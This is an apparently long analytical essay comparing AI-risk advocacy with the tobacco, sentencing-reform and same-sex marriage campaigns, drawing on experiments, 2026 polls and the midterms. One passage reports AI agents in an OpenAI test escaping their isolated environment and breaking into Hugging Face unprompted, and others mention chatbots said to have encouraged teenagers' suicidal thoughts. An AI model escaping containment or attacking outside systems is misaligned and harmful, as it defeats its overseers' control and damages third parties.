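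A surprising claim from opponents can also become less persuasive. If making it became a good way to get on television, they might make it with probability 0.2 even when it was false. The ratio would then fall from 6 to 1.5, and belief would rise to only 33%, about as much as if a stranger had made the claim. A politician who always breaks with his party has the same problem.

### Experiments with partisan messengers

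*Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested whether unlikely allies could counter a false rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A third of Americans believed the rumour in July 2010.

In May of that year Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults online. A control group read nothing, and another group read a news story containing only the rumour. A third group read the same story with a correction that quoted the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older people. The last two groups read the story and correction, plus a rejection of the rumour by either John Isakson, a Republican senator, or Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman. Berinsky then asked everyone whether the law made elderly patients meet officials to discuss options including euthanasia.

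| Share rejecting the rumour | Everyone | Attentive readers | Attentive readers a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 43% |
| Non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| With the Republican | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| With the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 53% |

In the full sample, Berinsky found no reliable difference between the three corrections. The Republican's correction stood out only among the 55% of people who passed two checks for careful reading. Even in that group, its nine-point lead over the Democrat's could be chance (p = 0.147), though its twelve-point lead over reading nothing probably isn't. It seemed to be the most effective of the three for Democratic readers as well as Republican ones, which suggests that people weren't simply following their own party.

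The choice of messenger more clearly affected support for the health law itself. Among attentive readers, 48% of those who read the Republican's quotation supported the law, compared with 37% of those who read the Democrat's. So a messenger from the expected side may do some harm. But the effect on belief in the rumour faded within a week, leaving people who had read the Republican's correction about as likely to reject the rumour as people who had read nothing.

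The experiment may understate an unlikely ally's influence, because Isakson had helped write the provision behind the rumour and had his own reasons to defend it. But campaigners usually can't choose an audience that reads carefully.

Benegal and Scruggs (2018) ran a similar test in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*. They gave people articles containing false information about the climate, then gave different groups a correction credited to a Republican, a Democrat or a scientist, as Salil Benegal explained to Michigan Public (2018). Corrections credited to Republicans were more persuasive than those credited to Democrats or scientists, whatever the reader's party, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*.

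Benegal and Scruggs think this may be because Republicans rarely say such things and can suffer politically when they do. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, called for action on climate change and lost his party's primary in 2010. In the Bayesian example, the risk of such a loss makes an opponent less likely to make the claim if it were false.

In both experiments, readers probably knew where each party stood, and the corrections concerned checkable facts. Forecasts about AI are harder to check, which might lead listeners to rely more on who is speaking, or to ignore everyone.

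### Who opposed the older campaigns

Tobacco control had an obvious opponent in the tobacco industry. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A politician's party was a less reliable sign of opposition. Mississippi's Democratic attorney general sued the companies that year, and the state's Republican governor later went to court to stop him. But many Republican senators voted for federal regulation in 2009, and the only Democrat to vote against it was Kay Hagan of North Carolina, which grows more tobacco than any other state.

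The most unlikely allies against tobacco were therefore people with ties to the companies. Patrick Reynolds, a grandson of the founder of R.J. Reynolds, told Congress in 1986 that it should ban cigarette advertising. His surname was on cigarette packets, so people would have expected him to side with the industry.

The parties differed on sentencing mostly in reputation. Republicans were known for being tough on crime, but Democrats voted for many of the same laws. A Democratic-majority House passed the 1986 law on crack cocaine by 392 votes to 16, and President Clinton signed another tough crime bill in 1994. So reformers had no party to campaign against. Still, most people assumed that conservatives wanted longer sentences, so Jerry Madden's work in Texas was surprising.

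David Dagan and Steven Teles argue in *Prison Break* (2016) that conservative politicians changed their minds because they heard the case from conservatives they trusted. This mechanism differs from surprise, because a Republican legislator may already suspect that prisons cost too much and learn from someone like Madden mainly that he can say so and keep his seat. In 2018, all twelve senators who voted against the First Step Act were Republicans, but 38 Republicans voted for it.

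The parties eventually divided more clearly over same-sex marriage than over tobacco or sentencing, but the divide took a long time to form. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which stopped the federal government from recognising same-sex marriages. Most Democrats in both chambers voted for it, and Clinton signed it. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president in 2004, opposed same-sex marriage, and Obama did not endorse it until May 2012. For much of this period, conservative churches were more clearly the opposition than either party was.

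Republicans who broke with their party to support same-sex marriage took a political risk. In 2011, four Republican state senators in New York provided the votes needed to pass a same-sex marriage bill. After the 2012 elections, only one of them was still in the senate.

The claim that the public knew who opposed the cause is right about tobacco, half right about sentencing, and right about marriage only in the later years. In 1996, a voter who knew that a politician was a Democrat could infer little about his view of same-sex marriage. AI advocates who worry that their issue has no clear sides are in a similar position, but the marriage campaign shows that sides can form later.

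### Where American politicians stand on AI

The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill suggests that party had little to do with senators' positions on AI, but the margin exaggerates how much they agreed. Marsha Blackburn had been negotiating a compromise with Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the ban. When she abandoned the talks, the ban had clearly lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn was also worried about things other than extinction, including AI imitations of Tennessee musicians' voices. Leicht is probably right that Blackburn and Steve Bannon expressed popular opposition in a way that Republicans would listen to. But the public was opposed to letting technology companies escape state law, and people can share that view without fearing a catastrophe.

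Some politicians have since gone much further. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). That month he and Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has introduced a bill that would place new legal liability on AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

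Neither Sanders nor Bannon is a particularly unlikely ally, though they are an odd pair. Sanders has spent decades attacking billionaires, and Bannon has been hostile to large technology companies for years. Most listeners would expect either of them to say that a few rich men in California are endangering everybody else. In the invented example, two known supporters who had reached their views independently would raise belief from 25% to only about 30%. Sanders and Bannon's joint appearance is probably more useful to other politicians. A Republican who votes to restrict AI can cite Bannon to show that he hasn't joined the left.

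President Trump has taken the other side. In late September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). After the November elections he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI. His main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage.

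Yet on 29 September Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump has described it as "morally binding". It makes him harder to cast as the opponent, because he dismisses the danger but has signed a document about controlling it, alongside executives who have called for a slower pace.

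### What voters think

For several years, Republican voters worried about AI more than Democrats did. By June 2025 both parties were about equally worried, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Their views on regulation differed, according to the headline of Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

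In most polls from 2026, Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov (2026) asked in May whether AI was developing too fast, and asked a similar question about three weeks later. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September. The Blaze reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from mid-September, which grouped people by their 2024 vote instead of by party.

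| Poll in 2026 | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is developing too fast | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Ortutay and Sanders, September | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | not given | about 50% |
| The Blaze, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% (left) | not given | 61% (right) |
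| The Blaze, September | Pause AI development | 58% (left) | not given | 44% (right) |
| ABC News, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| ABC News, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |

On whether AI is developing too fast, the gap between the parties was nine points in early May, five points a few weeks later and about 25 points in September. Almost all of the change is among Republicans. Trump spent part of September arguing against a slowdown, but the polls are weak evidence that his voters followed him, because the September poll came from a different organisation and polls like these are noisy. YouGov's figure for independents fell by ten points in three weeks for no obvious political reason.

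The Politico poll suggests that the parties disagree less about the danger than about the remedy. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters in particular also wanted to keep a lead over China. If keeping that lead is the real dividing line, the most useful unlikely ally might be a well-known China hawk who wanted to slow down anyway. Someone like Bannon could tell Republicans that AI companies are dangerous, but many of them already think so.

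Many voters don't see AI as their party's issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, and that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own side would handle it better. About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, including most people in both parties. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI in September. Both findings could be true if voters prefer Democrats when forced to choose but don't trust them much.

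### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped shape key races. Opponents of data centres also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 that would have helped it, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

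Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek panel that Democrats and Republicans didn't differ much in these local votes. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the issue out of party politics, but the places that voted were not typical of the country. Ohio accounted for 21 of the successful restrictions, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*. Towns that vote on data centres have also probably already argued about one.

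Politicians of both parties became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. They included Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won.

It is less clear that AI decided many votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the same panel that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1%. Yet MeriTalk reports an NBC exit poll in which 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. The results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter may call AI a major factor when asked about it directly, but name the cost of living when asked what mattered most.

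Opposition to data centres is also only loosely connected to concern about AI catastrophe. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. When the researchers asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI and the industry. Many opponents would presumably drop their objection if the data centres were built in another county.

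Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and background. The researchers suggest that Republicans may have lost votes over the issue. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether people's views on data centres or their choice of candidate came first, and some people may have turned against data centres because candidates they liked opposed them.

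### What advocates gain and lose without camps

Most people who publicly warn about AI are strangers to their audience. In the invented example, it would take five strangers who had formed their views independently to raise belief from 25% to 65%, while one known opponent giving the same warning could raise it to 67%. Real speakers are rarely that independent. Many have read the same books and worked in the same few organisations, so the fifth speaker adds much less than the first.

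Advocates do benefit from the lack of fixed camps. Once an issue has them, most people who speak about it say what their side expects, and the other side discounts them. The Democratic congressman in Berinsky's study seems to have had this problem, since support for the health law was lowest among people who read his correction. A scientist who warns about AI today probably gets a fairer hearing from Republicans than one who warns about the climate, an issue on which the parties split long ago.

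Walter and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared American attitudes to AI science with attitudes to climate science and to science in general. People viewed AI science more negatively, but their views of it depended less on their politics. Their main complaint was that AI scientists were not careful enough about unintended consequences. This complaint supports the argument that AI is risky, but it also counts against the people who usually make that argument, since many of them are AI scientists. The study predates the arguments of autumn 2026, and the party gaps in that year's polls suggest that it should be repeated.

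For an advocate who needs a law, the lack of camps probably helps more than it hurts. Persuading voters one at a time is slow, and the effects in Berinsky's experiment had mostly gone within a week. But a bill needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The First Step Act passed with Republican votes and was signed by a Republican president, and it would have been much harder to pass if supporting it had marked a politician as a Democrat.

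### Whether camps are forming

AI shows signs of becoming a party issue. The day after the midterms, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wrote that her party's first priorities should include a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed. Jace Yarbrough, a newly elected Republican from Texas, has said the country must beat China on AI.

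Democratic voters seem to want their leaders to take up AI regulation. A Hart Research poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states found that 88% wanted the next presidential nominee to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). The results deserve some caution because they were presented at an event run by Who Decides, a group that favours regulation, and because it is easy to agree in a poll that a candidate should have a plan.

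But Trump is an unusual opponent. Ortutay and Sanders found that 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, and half of Republicans still thought the technology was developing too fast. The industry's biggest political network supported candidates from both parties. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. An opposing camp may therefore be forming around an unpopular industry with allies in both parties, as it did for tobacco. This would suit McCoy's campaign against billionaires better than it would suit a campaign against the technology itself.

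The new Congress should provide better evidence. If Hawley and other Republican critics of AI vote for restrictions that Democrats have written, the parties are not yet firmly divided on the issue, but if they vote only for their own bills, the parties probably are. If a Republican lost a primary for wanting to restrict AI, as Inglis did over climate change, his defeat would be a warning to the rest. Polls by one organisation that asks the same question each time would best show whether the gap between Republican and Democratic voters is growing.

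Researchers could also repeat Berinsky's experiment with a warning about AI, credited to a Republican for some readers and to a Democrat for others. If the Republican were much more persuasive, it would mean the public had come to expect such warnings from Democrats. Advocates would then have a good reason to recruit Republicans, but would find it harder to persuade those they had not recruited.

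## Whether the harm has visible victims

Nobody has died in an AI catastrophe, so advocates have no victims to show the public. Sceptics of the comparison think this is a serious disadvantage, because the older campaigns had identified victims. But several of the older victories came before the public knew any victim by name, and a famous death helped create one of the laws that sentencing reformers later spent decades trying to undo.

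### Victims in the older campaigns

Same-sex marriage fits the sceptics' account best. When Thea Spyer died in 2009, her widow, Edith Windsor, was charged $363,053 in federal estate tax because the federal government did not recognise their marriage. She would have owed nothing if Spyer had been a man. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour in 2013. That July, Jim Obergefell married John Arthur, who was dying of motor neurone disease, in a medical plane on a runway in Maryland. They then sued Ohio, their home state, so that Arthur's death certificate would name Obergefell as his husband.

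Advocates of same-sex marriage could point to real couples even in the years when they kept losing, but they later learned to present those couples differently. In 2008, opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage mostly left gay couples out of their television advertisements and talked about rights. The winning campaigns of 2012 talked more about love and commitment, and often showed gay people's parents and grandparents. Support for same-sex marriage was rising anyway, so the new advertisements may have made less difference than campaigners believe.

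Sentencing reformers could also point to well-known victims. In 2004 Weldon Angelos, a music producer from Utah, was sentenced to 55 years in prison for small marijuana sales. Almost all of that time was added because he had guns. Federal law added 25 years for every gun charge after the first, even for someone with no previous conviction. The judge who had to impose the sentence called it "unjust, cruel, and even irrational". The First Step Act later limited the 25-year penalty to people already convicted of the same kind of offence.

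Alice Johnson was serving life without parole for a first drug offence when the celebrity Kim Kardashian took up her case. President Trump freed her in June 2018 and signed the First Step Act six months later. Her story probably helped the bill, although the House had already passed an early version in May.

Texas legislators, by contrast, acted on a forecast that the state would run short of prison beds, a harm that had not happened yet and existed only as a number. It helped that the forecast covered only five years and came from the state's own analysts, neither of which is true of AI forecasts.

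Identified victims also helped to fill the prisons in the first place. Len Bias, a college basketball star, died of a cocaine overdose in June 1986, two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him. His death led Congress to pass its 100-to-1 law on crack cocaine by October. It was a bad law, aimed at the wrong form of the drug. Many people assumed that Bias had smoked crack, although he had probably taken powder.

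Tobacco control won its first laws with statistics. The 1964 Surgeon General's report compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, and Congress acted without a famous victim. Victims who did become known often helped the cause less than campaigners might have hoped. Rose Cipollone of New Jersey died of lung cancer in 1984. Four years later a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first such award against a cigarette company, but held her 80% responsible for her own illness. An appeals court threw out the award, and her family eventually dropped the case.

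Second-hand smoke gave the campaign victims who were harder to blame than smokers. Norma Broin, a flight attendant who had never smoked, learned that she had lung cancer at 32. She led a lawsuit on behalf of other flight attendants, and in 1997 the tobacco companies agreed to pay $300 million for research. Even here, though, Congress acted first, banning smoking on nearly all domestic flights in 1989, two years before Broin sued.

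A campaign can win without identified victims, at least when it has good data and a government willing to act on it. When victims are identified, its success depends heavily on whether the public thinks they brought the harm on themselves.

### What one victim does to an audience

The identified-victim effect is people's greater willingness to help a particular person than an anonymous group. The best-known experiments are in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. They paid people $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others read statistics about hunger in Africa.

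In one of the experiments, people who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and people who read the statistics gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so telling donors how large the problem was seemed to make them less generous.

The finding has not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated two of the experiments online with about 1,000 people and found essentially no difference in how people responded to Rokia and to the statistics. Lee and Feeley had already combined 41 earlier results in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05, which means the type of victim explains about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's responses. The effect may be larger in some settings, such as an appeal with a photograph of a poor child, but a campaign shouldn't count on it.

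The cause of the effect, when it occurs, is also unclear. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered four explanations: an identified victim is more vivid, the harm is certain, people are deciding after it has happened rather than before, and the victim is the whole group at risk, so helping one person solves the entire problem. Their experiments favoured the last. If it were the main explanation, extinction should be unusually moving, since everyone is at risk and a successful policy would save everyone. But messages about extinction do badly in tests, which suggests that vividness, certainty or timing matters more for AI.

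Donations are in any case a poor guide to support for laws. For *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people television news about poverty. Those who saw stories about individual poor people were more likely to hold the poor responsible, while those who saw reports on poverty as a general problem were more likely to blame society and government. A story about one person can raise sympathy and still leave viewers thinking that the solution is for that person to behave differently, which seems to be how the jury that blamed Rose Cipollone saw her case.

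One experiment has tested whether a visible victim makes people more worried about AI. Tabi Ward led it as an undergraduate thesis, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes the results. The researchers wrote short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. For each risk, one version described a single victim and another gave statistics. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how worried they were about AI before and after reading one story.

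All the stories increased concern, but those about a single victim increased it more. Readers also found these stories more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. The most compelling story was about someone killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Unlike the others, it was fictional and set in the future.

This is encouraging for AI advocates because it suggests that a victim doesn't have to be real to be effective. But the nerve agent story was both fictional and on a different subject from the others, so either difference could explain its success. The researchers measured worry, which may not lead to action. A reader who commented on the study sensibly warned that concern is a good goal only if people also come to understand something true.

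### Three tests of messages about AI

Other researchers have compared warnings about extinction with warnings about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked people which messages would make them take action. Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial, which it described in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. SciTechDaily covered their work in *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025).

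| Study | Participants | Task | Result for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Choose between messages on six themes | Lowest average score |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Read arguments about 11 harms | Least willingness to act |
| Hoes and Gilardi | More than 10,000 Americans and Britons | Read headlines about AI | More fear of catastrophe, with no loss of concern about present harms |

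Trippenbach and colleagues used a method called maximum difference scaling. They wrote 18 messages, three on each theme, and showed each person four at a time in 15 rounds. In every round the person picked the most and the least compelling message. A simple way to score the results is:

*score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown*

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and inequality, mental health and extinction did worse. Extinction came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so summaries of the study that say it came last in every demographic group are not quite right.

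The method ranks messages well but can't show how well any of them works. Each round produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero even if all 18 messages are excellent. Suppose a message about extinction would get 50 people in 100 to sign a petition, and every other message would get 55. If people could sense the difference, they would choose extinction as least compelling every time it appeared, although it was nearly as good as the rest. People were also predicting what would move them, and they may have been wrong.

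Social Change Lab's trial comes closer to measuring action, because participants could sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did. Its results match the American study's on extinction but not on jobs. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Truthout notes that people asked without prompting mention jobs more than any other problem. The American researchers' focus groups suggest why this concern doesn't lead to action. People cared about their jobs but thought retraining was their own responsibility, much as smokers once thought about quitting.

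The index's top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled every score against the most effective harm. The 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. The lab also calls environmental harm the "strongest predictor" of willingness to act. Campaigners could use this finding to decide what to say if it means that reading about the environment made people more willing to act, but not if it means that people who already cared about the environment were more willing whatever they read.

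The trial also reportedly found that reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. If so, people may find the idea of extinction easier to accept when they can picture how it would happen.

Two of the three teams had some interest in the outcome. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI risk, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. The team recommends the strategy its results support. Social Change Lab's fundraising page on Manifund, a website for charitable projects, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its backers, and the lab's founder used to work with Extinction Rebellion. A finding that environmental harm works best is convenient for such a group. But the lab registered its plans before collecting data, which limits its freedom to pick the results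 it liked, and the two teams reached the same conclusion about extinction using different methods in different countries.

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but people took present harms just as seriously as before and remained more worried about them. Campaigners against present harms fear that dramatic predictions crowd out problems such as biased software, but given this result, they and the advocates warning of catastrophe can probably both be heard. Alex McCoy and John Sherman hope that people who come to care about a present harm will go on to care about extinction, but the study doesn't show this.

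### How worried people already are

Advocates who think that warnings about extinction have backfired sometimes cite figures from Seismic, in which worry about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues say that about 60% of people have been concerned in various polls and that this figure has held steady, and their evidence includes research by Seismic.

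Seismic surveyed people in five countries in June 2025. A single survey can't show a trend, so the fall in concern must come from a comparison with an earlier poll, which may have used different wording or covered different countries. Other evidence fits the steady figure better. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans in October 2025, in which 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The questions measured expectations rather than worry, but a collapse in concern would be surprising given those answers.

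Salience, or how high people rank an issue among the problems they want dealt with, is a separate matter. In Seismic's 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. By spring 2026, AI harming politics ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, both above climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). That looks like a large change, but neither fear is about extinction, and people can fear something without wanting the government to deal with it first.

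80,000 Hours, which advises people on socially useful careers, accepts in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that AI is not yet a top priority for most voters, but expects future incidents to change this suddenly. If so, advocates may need to focus less on finding the perfect message now and more on preparing to explain the next incident.

### Harms that have already happened

There are identified victims of AI, though not of AI catastrophe. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that its product caused his death and has argued that he misused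 it.

These deaths attracted attention that years of warnings about extinction had not. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches for "AI suicide", "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped when news broke of the deaths of the two boys and a man in Belgium. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the big open letters and the first international AI safety summit, then rose after the Raine case. Search data can't show who was searching or what they did next, but the timing suggests that a named teenager's death made people think about regulation when experts' statements had not.

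Lawyers have begun to treat AI companies like tobacco companies. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has settled and that more than 20 lawsuits are pending against OpenAI. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that has contributed to suicides and mass shootings, and seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Courts have declined to give chatbots the legal protection that websites have for what their users post.

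The resemblance to tobacco is limited. OpenAI's argument about misuse resembles the cigarette companies' argument about personal responsibility, though it will probably work less well when the user was a child. Florida, like the states that sued in the 1990s, is hard to blame for the harm. But those states could add up the medical bills for a very common disease, and the statistical evidence linking smoking to cancer was overwhelming by then. It is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a particular suicide, or to count how many suicides chatbots have caused.

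An incident in July 2026 came closer to what advocates fear. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack a real company. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

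After that incident, it is hard to describe loss of control as purely theoretical, but the victim was a technology company, and it survived. The incidents most like the feared catastrophe have not had the most sympathetic victims.

| Case | Who suffered | Resemblance to losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' suicides linked to chatbots | Named children | Partial, since the makers say they did not want their products to behave this way |
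| The arrest of Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match | A named man | Slight, since the software made an error and police relied on it |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | A company | Close, since agents left their test and attacked an outside target |
| Human extinction | Nobody so far | This is the feared outcome |

Advocates can try to connect these cases by saying that developers don't know how to make their systems behave reliably. That fairly describes the Hugging Face break-in, but the teenagers' deaths are more ambiguous. If a company could have prevented them by spending more on safeguards or making its chatbot less absorbing, the deaths are evidence of negligence, and a court can punish negligence without anyone concluding that AI systems are becoming uncontrollable.

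Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. They reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. So a forecast, with no victims, brought in nearly seven times as many volunteers a week as a real attack. PauseAI was also organising protests in three cities that week, and many of those who heard Coxon had presumably heard about the break-in at Hugging Face. People who volunteer for PauseAI are also unusual. But the numbers are a reason to doubt that a movement against AI catastrophe needs a victim before it can recruit.

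### From present harms to laws on catastrophe

If present harms are what move most people, advocates need to know whether laws about those harms can also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think they can. A legislature that wanted to prevent more suicides linked to chatbots might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for damage and protect whistleblowers. These rules would also help against more dangerous systems, and the officials who enforced them would gain experience. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment", though they say the comparison is not a prediction.

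The strongest precedent comes from Britain. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about self-harm and suicide on social media. Her father, Ian, began speaking publicly about her death in January 2019, and that April the government proposed a legal duty of care for online platforms. In 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the following year.

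The Act covers far more than the material Molly had seen, including fraud, terrorism and children's access to pornography. It lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament refused, and in 2026 the government moved to bring AI chatbots under it.

The government had published plans for internet safety in October 2017, a month before Molly died, so her death was not the only cause of the law. Her father's campaign probably made the law stronger and harder to abandon.

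The more serious limit for AI advocates is that the law spread from one harm to others that also had victims, most of them identifiable. It gives Ofcom no power to stop a company from training a system that might escape human control. A law that began with chatbots and teenagers could likewise spread to scams, fake nude images and companion apps for the elderly without ever covering how companies train their most capable models.

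Smaller cases have followed this pattern. In 2024 Detroit settled with Robert Williams and agreed that police would no longer arrest people solely because of a facial recognition match. The settlement addressed only the practice that had hurt him. After the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that age limits and similar measures could satisfy the public without building any ability to govern AI, and that the industry might dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

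Two California laws from the autumn of 2025 also suggest that the causes are more separate than the theory implies. SB 243 regulates companion chatbots and followed the deaths of Setzer and Raine. It requires companies to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The governor signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243. It didn't grow out of the law about children, and no victims prompted it. But SB 53 is mild, and a stronger law might have needed public anger behind it.

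Social Change Lab found that anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The share of young Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a Gallup survey published in March 2026, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*. But people are usually angry at someone for something in particular. Those who are angry about a child's death want the company punished and the product changed. Leicht's warning about drift applies here because politicians can do both without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

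Still, voters may not need to fear catastrophe to support laws against it. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), people backed six AI policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Someone furious with AI companies over a teenager's death has no reason to object to a kill switch but is unlikely to ask for one, so advocates have to know which measure they want before the bill is written.

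## Whether there is one demand that can be won

Same-sex marriage comes closest to the bounded demand that sceptics of the comparison have in mind. Campaigners could state it in one sentence. A court, legislature or electorate could grant it, and anyone could see the result when clerks issued marriage licences to same-sex couples. The sentencing and tobacco campaigns never had a single demand like that. They won many smaller ones, and tobacco campaigners at least had a way to tell whether their victories were having a combined effect.

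### Marriage had one goal and several routes

Marriage campaigners who agreed on the goal still had to decide what to accept along the way. When Vermont offered civil unions in 2000, some worried that people would think the job was done. Evan Wolfson explained in Common Dreams that his rule was to ask for everything and then take what he could get. He accepted civil unions, and later argued that they were an unequal substitute for marriage. Opponents still fought the compromise and unseated sixteen Vermont lawmakers who had voted for it, according to Freedom to Marry, the national campaign that Wolfson launched in 2003.

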